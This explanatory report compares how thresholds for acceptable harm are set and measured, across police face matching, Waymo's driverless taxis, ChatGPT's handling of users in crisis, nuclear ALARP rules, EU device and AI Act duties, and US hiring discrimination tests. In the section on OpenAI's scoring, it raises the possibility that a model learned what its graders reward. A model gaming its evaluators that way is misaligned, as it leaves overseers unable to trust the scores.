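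"No significant difference" is a modest standard, since the old algorithm meets it for false positives at 0.85. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at that threshold, even though the rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. Its test of the replacement drew on the same collection of volunteers' photographs, so small differences would again be hard to detect (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). A better algorithm is still valuable, because it can find more of the right people at a setting that produces few false matches. Police would lose that benefit if they later lowered the threshold to obtain more leads.

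Few legal rules govern who may do that. The inspectors found no comprehensive statutory framework for the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they owe the public. On 4 November 2026 the government set out its plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a response to a public consultation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), issued the same day, promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

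William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He supported a single oversight body with powers to enforce compliance, and a statutory code of practice covering other public services as well as the police. But he also listed what the government had yet to explain, including how national technical standards would emerge, whether the oversight body would have enough resources, and who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable. The government may answer these questions when it lays its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

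The most important question about a match threshold is who sets it. The December 2025 *Summary* of the Idemia tests promised that the settings would rest on evidence and that someone would monitor their accuracy and fairness in use, but it left later changes to the police, "as a matter of operational policy". Unless the new law gives the watchdog a say, police chiefs could again lower the threshold without telling anyone outside policing.

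## Self-driving cars and chatbots at scale

Driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles, and more than 900 million people use OpenAI's ChatGPT every week. In both cases, a company decided that its system was safe enough to release. At this scale, even a very low failure rate can harm many people. The effect on safety is easier to measure for driverless taxis than for chatbots, because there are good records of how often human drivers crash but hardly any of how people in distress fare without a chatbot.

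### How far a car must drive to prove itself

The usual standard for a driverless car is to do better than human drivers. UN and EU rules use human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

In the United States, about 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. By the rule of three, they would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

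A car can be much safer than people and still fail this test:

| Car's true death rate compared with human drivers | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| 10% lower | 7% |
| 50% lower | 22% |
| 75% lower | 47% |
| 90% lower | 74% |

A developer whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers needs a longer test that allows for some deaths. A small difference is hard to distinguish from random variation in the number of deaths, so the developer would need about 25 billion miles of driving for an even chance of showing a 10 per cent improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

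### The case for releasing cars early

A year later, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers argued for releasing cars at about that level of safety. They compared a policy of allowing cars on the road once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios for how quickly the cars arrived, spread and improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in every condition in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The largest gains were hundreds of thousands of lives.

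The result depends on what happens after release. Suppose driverless cars replace human drivers on roads where 4,000 people would otherwise die each year. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90 per cent safer would save 3,600.

| Policy | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Wait ten years, then release at 90% safer | 36,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, reach 90% after ten years | 40,000 |
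| Release now at 10% safer, reach 90% after five years | 56,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, never improve | 8,000 |
| Release now, withdraw after two years, return at 90% safer after fifteen | 18,800 |

Releasing self-driving cars early is the better choice if they improve at least as fast as they would have off the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) assumed that they would improve faster, because driving on real roads speeds up development. Early release is the worse choice if the company treats approval as a reason to stop improving the cars, or if a bad crash turns the public against the technology. An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), warned that such a backlash could stop the industry.

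The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose impaired drivers account for 2 per cent of miles and crash 15 times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.28 times that of an unimpaired driver. A car that is 10 per cent safer than average still crashes about 15 per cent more often than an unimpaired driver, so switching to it raises a careful person's risk of crashing.

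Together, the two RAND studies imply that the policy that saves the most lives in the model uses a threshold that nobody can check by test driving in advance. A regulator who adopts that policy has to accept other evidence, such as simulations, and then monitor how the cars perform on the road.

### Waymo's crash record

The driverless taxi company Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes what has happened on the road so far. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

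| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These figures include every crash in each category, whoever was at fault. Human drivers would be expected to have about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 3. If the human figure is right, a count of 3 is consistent with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent. The result for all injuries is based on much larger numbers, about 180 crashes for Waymo compared with more than 1,000 expected for human drivers.

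Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US regulators require from all operators of driverless cars. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights these figures towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

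Two further steps make the comparison fairer. US regulators estimate that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look worse than they are.

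*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how rough such a comparison can be without these steps. It divides the number of self-driving car incidents in a public database by miles driven in California, and gets 1.67 per million miles. The paper warns against reading much into the similarity to the human rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes, because the database includes near misses and software faults, and some of its incidents happened outside California.

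#### Other evidence

Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, so evidence from other sources matters. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers, over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the study compared Waymo only with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment.

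*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among all US driverless operators with the mix among human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. If a car avoids one type of crash especially well, that type should make up a smaller share of its crashes. The paper finds a pattern that fits Waymo's own results, but this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

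In those results, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes fell only from 169 to 88, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In some of these, another driver must have hit the Waymo from behind, which its software can do less to prevent.

#### What the comparison leaves out

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges several gaps. The human rates don't account for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. None of its cities gets much snow. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count if it can't get the police report in time, so that count may later rise.

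The method also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. Police records leave out untouched vehicles too, so counting these crashes for Waymo would be unfair. But the comparison misses a crash between two other cars trying to avoid a Waymo that stopped suddenly. It also misses the harm to a patient whose ambulance gets stuck behind a Waymo.

Deaths are too rare to test separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's standard. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries for this reason, and also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, since a car that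 never speeds and can't be impaired by alcohol would start few fatal crashes.

The benefit also depends on what people would have done without a driverless taxi. At its current injury rate, Waymo can drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes increase. That is the right test, rather than Waymo's argument that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall driving by more than 80 per cent. Waymo is far from the 5.6-mile limit if most passengers would otherwise have driven, but a ride that replaces a train journey adds a small risk to the roads without removing any.

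None of these gaps seems large enough to reverse a difference of 82 per cent. They would matter much more for a car that was only 10 per cent safer than people, because an unmeasured difference in night driving could account for the entire 10 per cent.

### What counts as safe enough

Waymo says it decides whether a car is safe enough by looking for "absence of unreasonable risk" before each software release, rather than by relying on its crash comparison. UN and EU rules use the same standard. Waymo's staff break down the ways the system could cause harm, set acceptance criteria for each and check the evidence against them. The assessment covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, and staff set out the argument in a document called a safety case. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether those judgements were right. Outsiders can see how well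 its cars have done, but Waymo's public outline of the process does not give the pass marks, so they cannot tell how badly a new version would have to perform for the company to hold it back.

A pass mark based on human drivers would be much stricter in some cities than in others. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56. A self-driving car with a rate of 2.0 in both cities would have 70 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but slightly more than human drivers in Phoenix.

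People tend to want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the existing one. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced such demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept a car that is merely safer than the average driver.

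Waymo's cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 19 times fewer serious ones. On these measures, they pass the first standard in Liu, Yang and Xu's survey but fail the second. A car that only just met RAND's 10 per cent threshold would fail both, so the public may reject the policy that saves the most lives in RAND's model.

Even the lower rate would leave a lot of harm if all cars were driverless. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If every vehicle matched Waymo's record, about 35,000 vehicles a year would still be in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 670,000 at the human rate in Waymo's cities. The Waymo figure is rough because much of that driving is on freeways and country roads, where Waymo has little or no record.

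### How many chatbot users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. The second and third columns give its figures, and the last column applies them to a billion weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of a billion |
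|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. One person can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added together.

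These numbers measure people in distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of the 1.5 million would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and a good reply may have helped some of them. The nearest equivalent in driving would be a count of how often pedestrians step out in front of a car, which shows how many chances the car has to do harm but not how often it hits anyone.

The estimates are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. OpenAI compares finding them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of users, 500,000 of the 1.5 million would be false positives. The true number could be higher if the system missed some people in crisis. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

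### How OpenAI scores the replies

To measure harm rather than just distress, someone has to judge how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI worked with mental health experts to write detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them to train an updated version of its GPT-5 model. It then tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI explained in a supplement to its GPT-5 safety report that other language models graded the replies by checking whether they broke its policies. Clinicians separately compared the update's replies with those from an older model, GPT-4o.

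| Area | Acceptable replies, August 2025 version | Acceptable replies, October 2025 version | Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores are a proxy for what happens to users. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning what the graders reward. As a useful check on this, clinicians also judged the new version better, though by a smaller margin. The two sets of figures use different older models as baselines, so the size of the gap between them is hard to interpret.

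Clinicians also disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict on a reply in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases. If each had rated a random half of the replies as bad, they would still have agreed 50 per cent of the time. A score for conversations therefore depends on a standard that experts apply differently in about a quarter of cases, whereas a developer can measure a crash without deciding what good driving is.

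The test conversations were also unusually hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a 9 per cent failure rate on the suicide test doesn't mean that 9 per cent of suicidal users get a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65 per cent, but it did not give the rate before or after. If each of the 1.5 million users received one important reply a week, a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 3.5 per cent would still leave about 52,500 people with an unsatisfactory reply each week, and a fall from 1 to 0.35 per cent would leave about 5,250.

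#### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI came closer to publishing such a rate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had it rewrite the final reply in real conversations with an earlier model, then used software to label the results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that replies breaking OpenAI's mental health rules would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of all replies, while those breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. OpenAI accepted the increase because the absolute rate was low and the model met its "safety bar", but did not say where that bar was.

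If users send a billion messages a day, 0.02 per cent is 200,000 bad replies daily. The percentage looks small partly because the total includes every request for a recipe or code. In October 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01 per cent of messages. The two percentages come from different dates and use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would be wrong. But bad replies can be rare overall and still be common among replies to people in crisis, so a safety threshold would be more informative if it applied to those replies alone.

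Rewriting only the last reply also misses harm that builds up over a long exchange. To catch this, another OpenAI test has software play a user in distress through an entire conversation, a method announced in February in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In August, the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm was 96.7 per cent for the model then in use and 90.1 per cent for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The rate of unacceptable replies had therefore tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. On a test of single replies, the two models scored almost the same, at 93.7 and 93.4 per cent.

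OpenAI released the new model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad replies during trials with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The trials are more reassuring if they were large, but OpenAI did not report their size with the result. A trial with 100,000 conversations in each group could easily miss a rise in bad replies from 1 to 3 per 100,000 conversations, while one with several million would almost certainly detect it.

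The next model reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI has also added protections outside the model, including a feature that can alert a person the user has chosen, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. This feature needs its own threshold, with the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as in police face matching.

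### One threshold, two verdicts

Suppose a regulator allowed any AI system to fail in up to 0.02 per cent of uses, the rate that OpenAI forecast for mental health replies. If each five-mile taxi ride counted as a use and each crash with an injury counted as a failure, the limit would allow 200 such crashes per million rides. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 19 and Waymo has about 3, so the limit would permit a taxi about ten times as dangerous as a human driver.

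For a chatbot, the same limit could be too strict or too lenient. A failure is a reply that breaks the company's policy, and most of these replies may do no lasting damage. With 200,000 of them a day, there would be about one serious injury every five days if one reply in a million led to one, and 200 a day if one in a thousand did. Nobody has measured this proportion, so nobody can tell from the failure rate alone whether the system is acceptable.

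A relative standard, such as being safer than what the system replaces, works better for cars than for chatbots because people already know how much harm human driving causes. The alternative to a chatbot might be a friend, a crisis line, a web search or nobody at all. A reply that falls short of what a psychiatrist would write may still be better than nothing when no other help is available. OpenAI mostly compares each model with earlier ones, which can show progress but not whether the first model did more good than harm.

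Car crashes are also easier to record than harm from chatbots. A crash happens at a known time and place, and often leaves damage that police, insurers and regulators can each record separately. Harm from a conversation may appear offline weeks later, and the company holds most of the evidence. Lawsuits reveal some cases. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that a court had recently combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people, but not how common such harm is, because many families never see the conversations or choose not to sue. People whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have even less reason to report it.

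Researchers can measure much of the residual harm from driverless taxis by observation, about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and show that it is lower than the harm from human drivers. They can't identify which of those crashes a human driver would have avoided. For chatbots, observation has so far shown how many users are vulnerable and how often replies break a company's rules. To measure the harm itself, a company could give an update to a random half of consenting users first, then ask both groups weeks later about their health and any emergency treatment. Independent researchers would need access to all the results, including any unfavourable to the update. Suicides are so rare that such a study might still detect only less severe harms, much as Waymo's record can establish a fall in injuries but not yet in deaths.

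## Legal limits and legal duties to keep reducing harm

A company whose system does less harm than the people it replaces, as Waymo's taxis do, may still be able to prevent more harm. Some legal rules require the company only to meet a numerical limit, while others require it to keep reducing harm wherever that is reasonable or feasible.

Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans, and the software misses eight serious illnesses a year. Having a radiologist reread the doubtful scans would cost £20,000 a year and find three of the eight. Rereading all the other scans would cost another £5 million a year and find one more.

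| Rule | What the hospital must do | Illnesses still missed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Miss no more than ten a year | Nothing | 8 |
| Reduce misses as far as is reasonable | Reread the doubtful scans | 5 |
| Reduce misses as far as is feasible | Reread every scan | 4 |

The limit of ten is simple to check, but it gives the hospital no reason to spend £20,000 to find three illnesses. The feasibility rule requires the hospital to spend £5 million to find one, when the same money would pay for rereading doubtful scans at 250 similar hospitals, which would find 750. The reasonableness rule avoids both results, but someone has to judge what is reasonable.

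### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as a duty to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The usual test, from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, is that an employer must take a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

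The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces this duty at nuclear sites. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells inspectors to look for what more the company could do and why it shouldn't do it. Whether the company can afford a measure is irrelevant.

The law gives no figure for gross disproportion. The guide cites figures that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, he proposed that a company should spend up to three times the value of the safety benefit. For risks to the public, he proposed a factor of about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is higher.

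Suppose the hospital values finding an illness at £100,000. Rereading doubtful scans costs £20,000 and brings a benefit of £300,000, so the hospital must do it. Rereading all the remaining scans costs 50 times its benefit, so the hospital can refuse. If better technology cut that cost to £150,000, only 1.5 times the benefit, the hospital would probably have to reread them too.

#### The limits and the zone between them

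British regulators also use numerical limits. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, gives them as one person's risk of death per year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lower limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A risk above the upper limit is "unacceptable", and ONR may consider shutting the facility down. A risk between the limits is "tolerable" if the company has reduced it to ALARP. A risk below the lower limit is "broadly acceptable", comparable to everyday risks such as crossing the road.

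The legal duty applies in all three zones. A company can be above the upper limit after doing everything reasonably practicable, or below the lower limit having failed to make a cheap improvement. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements below the lower limit so that they can concentrate on larger risks. The lower limit is therefore a stopping rule only for the regulator, although a company that expects no questions has less reason to keep looking for improvements.

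These limits apply to each person's risk, so they don't limit the total harm. A system that exposed 50 million people to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death would be exactly at the lower limit and cause about 50 deaths a year. ONR's draft has separate levels for accidents that kill 100 people or more, with an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower limit of 1 in 10 million. Those levels suit a reactor, which might harm many people at once, but they would not cover 50 separate deaths across a country.

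### When the duty becomes a ratchet

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, told the British government that ALARP had become too demanding. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes a "ratchet" that keeps pushing risks down even when the benefit is negligible.

Its main example is ONR's lower level for the radiation that people living near a nuclear site receive in normal operation. Under the standard model, each millisievert adds 1 in 20,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so a risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 millisieverts, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

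The level was meant to show inspectors where to stop, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treated it as a target. ONR also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the risk had hardly changed. This is an example of Simon's rising aspiration level, since the regulator tightened the standard because companies had found it easy to meet.

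In one case, the designers of a reactor added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that limit was the public one of 1 millisievert a year, the filters reduced a neighbour's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million. If 10,000 people each had their risk reduced by that much, the filters would prevent one death every 20,000 years.

The example is good evidence that an open duty can waste money, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the Taskforce chose its cases to illustrate the problem and did not count the worthwhile improvements the same duty produced. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the government's reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down safety risks.

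The Taskforce considered a safe harbour, a fixed level at which the law would treat a risk as ALARP, but preferred a presumption. Regulators would treat any risk at or below the lower limit as ALARP unless they had "strong and compelling reasons" not to. The Taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test. The law firm Burges Salmon traces this idea to the Supreme Court case *Quantum v Baker*, in which a judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the Act. Under a proportionality test, the hospital might no longer have to adopt a measure costing 1.5 times its benefit.

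The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promised a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" and an expert panel on how the nuclear industry should apply the limits. It left the legal dose limits unchanged. The panel was due to report by June, but Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. ONR's draft renames the lower level from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" and states that nobody should view it as a target. ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to a notice in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

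In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). Companies would still have to obey fixed dose limits but would no longer have to go below them where possible. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the old standard had been a fair idea but that people disagreed about what was reasonable. Beyond Nuclear International objects in *Reframing radiation exposure as a "benefit"* (2026) that the commission's own analysis lists higher exposure of workers and the public among the benefits of the change.

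If the law set only a fixed limit of 1 millisievert a year, with no duty to keep reducing exposure, a plant that now exposes its neighbours to 0.1 millisieverts a year could save money by letting this increase tenfold and still comply. Under the standard model of radiation risk, each neighbour's added risk of fatal cancer from a year's exposure would rise from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000.

### Acceptable risk in medical devices

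The conflict between the two kinds of rule has been most explicit in European law on medical devices. Manufacturers use an international standard, ISO 14971, to manage risk. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a risk that meets them needs no further reduction. This approach is common in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the last stage of risk management as reducing risk until it is acceptable.

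Suppose the maker of a drug pump scores each hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, multiplies the two, and accepts anything up to 4. The maker would then accept a fault that scores 2 on each, even if a €1 part would prevent it. But EU law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", so the maker has to add the part.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recounts a long dispute over how expensive a part must be before a manufacturer can refuse to use it. In 2010 the European Commission objected to the European version of ISO 14971 because it let manufacturers weigh costs, much as ALARP does. A later clarification ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew when they could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep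 their cost calculations in a separate document.

The current device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, with one limit, which is that they must not make the balance of benefit and risk worse. For instance, a surgical tool that cuts tissue with an electric current would be safer at lower power, but the patient would be worse off if it no longer cut properly. This limit protects the device's usefulness but does not mention its price. In practice, assessors accept "state of the art" safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that "state of the art" seems to mean current good practice in the industry, which is much less than everything possible.

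### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets both a limit on risk and a duty to reduce it for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the developer, must judge the remaining risk acceptable and must also eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. A system with acceptable remaining risk can therefore still violate the Act if its provider left out a feasible improvement.

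Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. They opposed the Commission's original wording, which required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible". The phrase came from the medical device rules, but the Commission left out the condition that reducing risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A developer can always add another safeguard, so the duty, read literally, would never end. The two authors expected companies to stop somewhere anyway and hide their reasons, as some device makers had been advised to do.

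They wanted the law to apply a standard of reasonableness, as courts do in negligence cases. A court considers how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. A reasonableness standard can also be stricter than a duty to do everything feasible, because a system may remain too dangerous for the good it does even after its developer has tried every safeguard.

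They also took seriously the objection that reasonableness requires value judgements, which a company that profits from a system will tend to make in its own favour. A demand to do everything possible at least signals that regulators won't tolerate carelessness. In response, they proposed giving safety more weight than cost and having regulators and affected people help decide what is acceptable. They suggested ALARP as a compromise because it excuses a company from reducing risk further only when the cost is grossly disproportionate.

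Britain's nuclear industry is a difficult example for this proposal. If the Taskforce is right, nuclear companies were unsure when to stop reducing risk even though the law let them consider cost. A reasonableness standard allows companies to stop at some point, but a regulator still has to say roughly where that point is.

The adopted Act took something from each side:

| Point | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
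|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risk | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Remaining risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged acceptable | Judged acceptable |
| Weighing safeguards against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts and affected groups | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Mentioned only in the preamble |

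The adopted Article 9 also covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information, a limit proposed by the EU's Council of ministers. It calls for an "appropriate balance" in meeting its requirements. A developer could cite both passages to argue that cost matters, but the words "technically feasible" suggest that it does not, and the Act leaves regulators and courts to settle the conflict. Developers must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set themselves beforehand, as the Act gives no figures.

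The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the necessary technical standards. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission will be able to limit the Act's application where product laws already contain similar requirements, and that machinery has its own arrangement. Companies that provide general-purpose models have separate duties and a separate code.

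Standards may matter more than the wording of the law, because the law presumes that a developer who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the requirements it covers. If a standard contains a pass mark, many developers will stop there, and the duty to keep reducing harm will work like a fixed limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies should set pass marks, because most of their members come from industry and have little experience of human rights.

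### The four-fifths rule

US discrimination law has used a numerical threshold since 1978. Under federal hiring guidelines, agencies compare applicants' pass rates in a selection procedure across groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group, whether or not the employer intended it.

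Suppose an employer uses software to choose people for interview:

| Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 500 of 1,000 | 410 of 1,000 | 0.82 | No |
| 980 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 0.82 | No |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Yes |

When the software selects 500 men and 410 women, it passes the test, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 if men and women were equally likely to be selected. When it selects 980 men and 800 women, it also passes, although it rejects women ten times as often as men. With only ten applicants in each group, a gap of two people is very weak evidence of unequal treatment, and selecting one more woman would change the test result.

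The guidelines allow for these problems. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In 1979 the agencies called the figure a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious differences, not a legal definition. ONR now gives its lower limit almost exactly the same role.

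The Supreme Court also refused to let employers rely on a good overall result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to screen candidates for promotion. About 54 per cent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 per cent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones. The court held that these promotion rates didn't excuse the test, because the law protects each person the test unfairly excluded, not only the group as a whole.

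### Less discriminatory alternatives

An employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that another procedure would meet the employer's needs with less adverse impact, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

This matters for machine learning because developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose model A selects 500 men and 410 women for interview, while model B selects 480 men and 430 women, and the people they select do equally well in the job. Both models pass the four-fifths test, so an employer who checks only whether a model passes has no reason to prefer B. A duty to choose the less discriminatory alternative favours B, which gives 20 more women an interview without lowering job performance.

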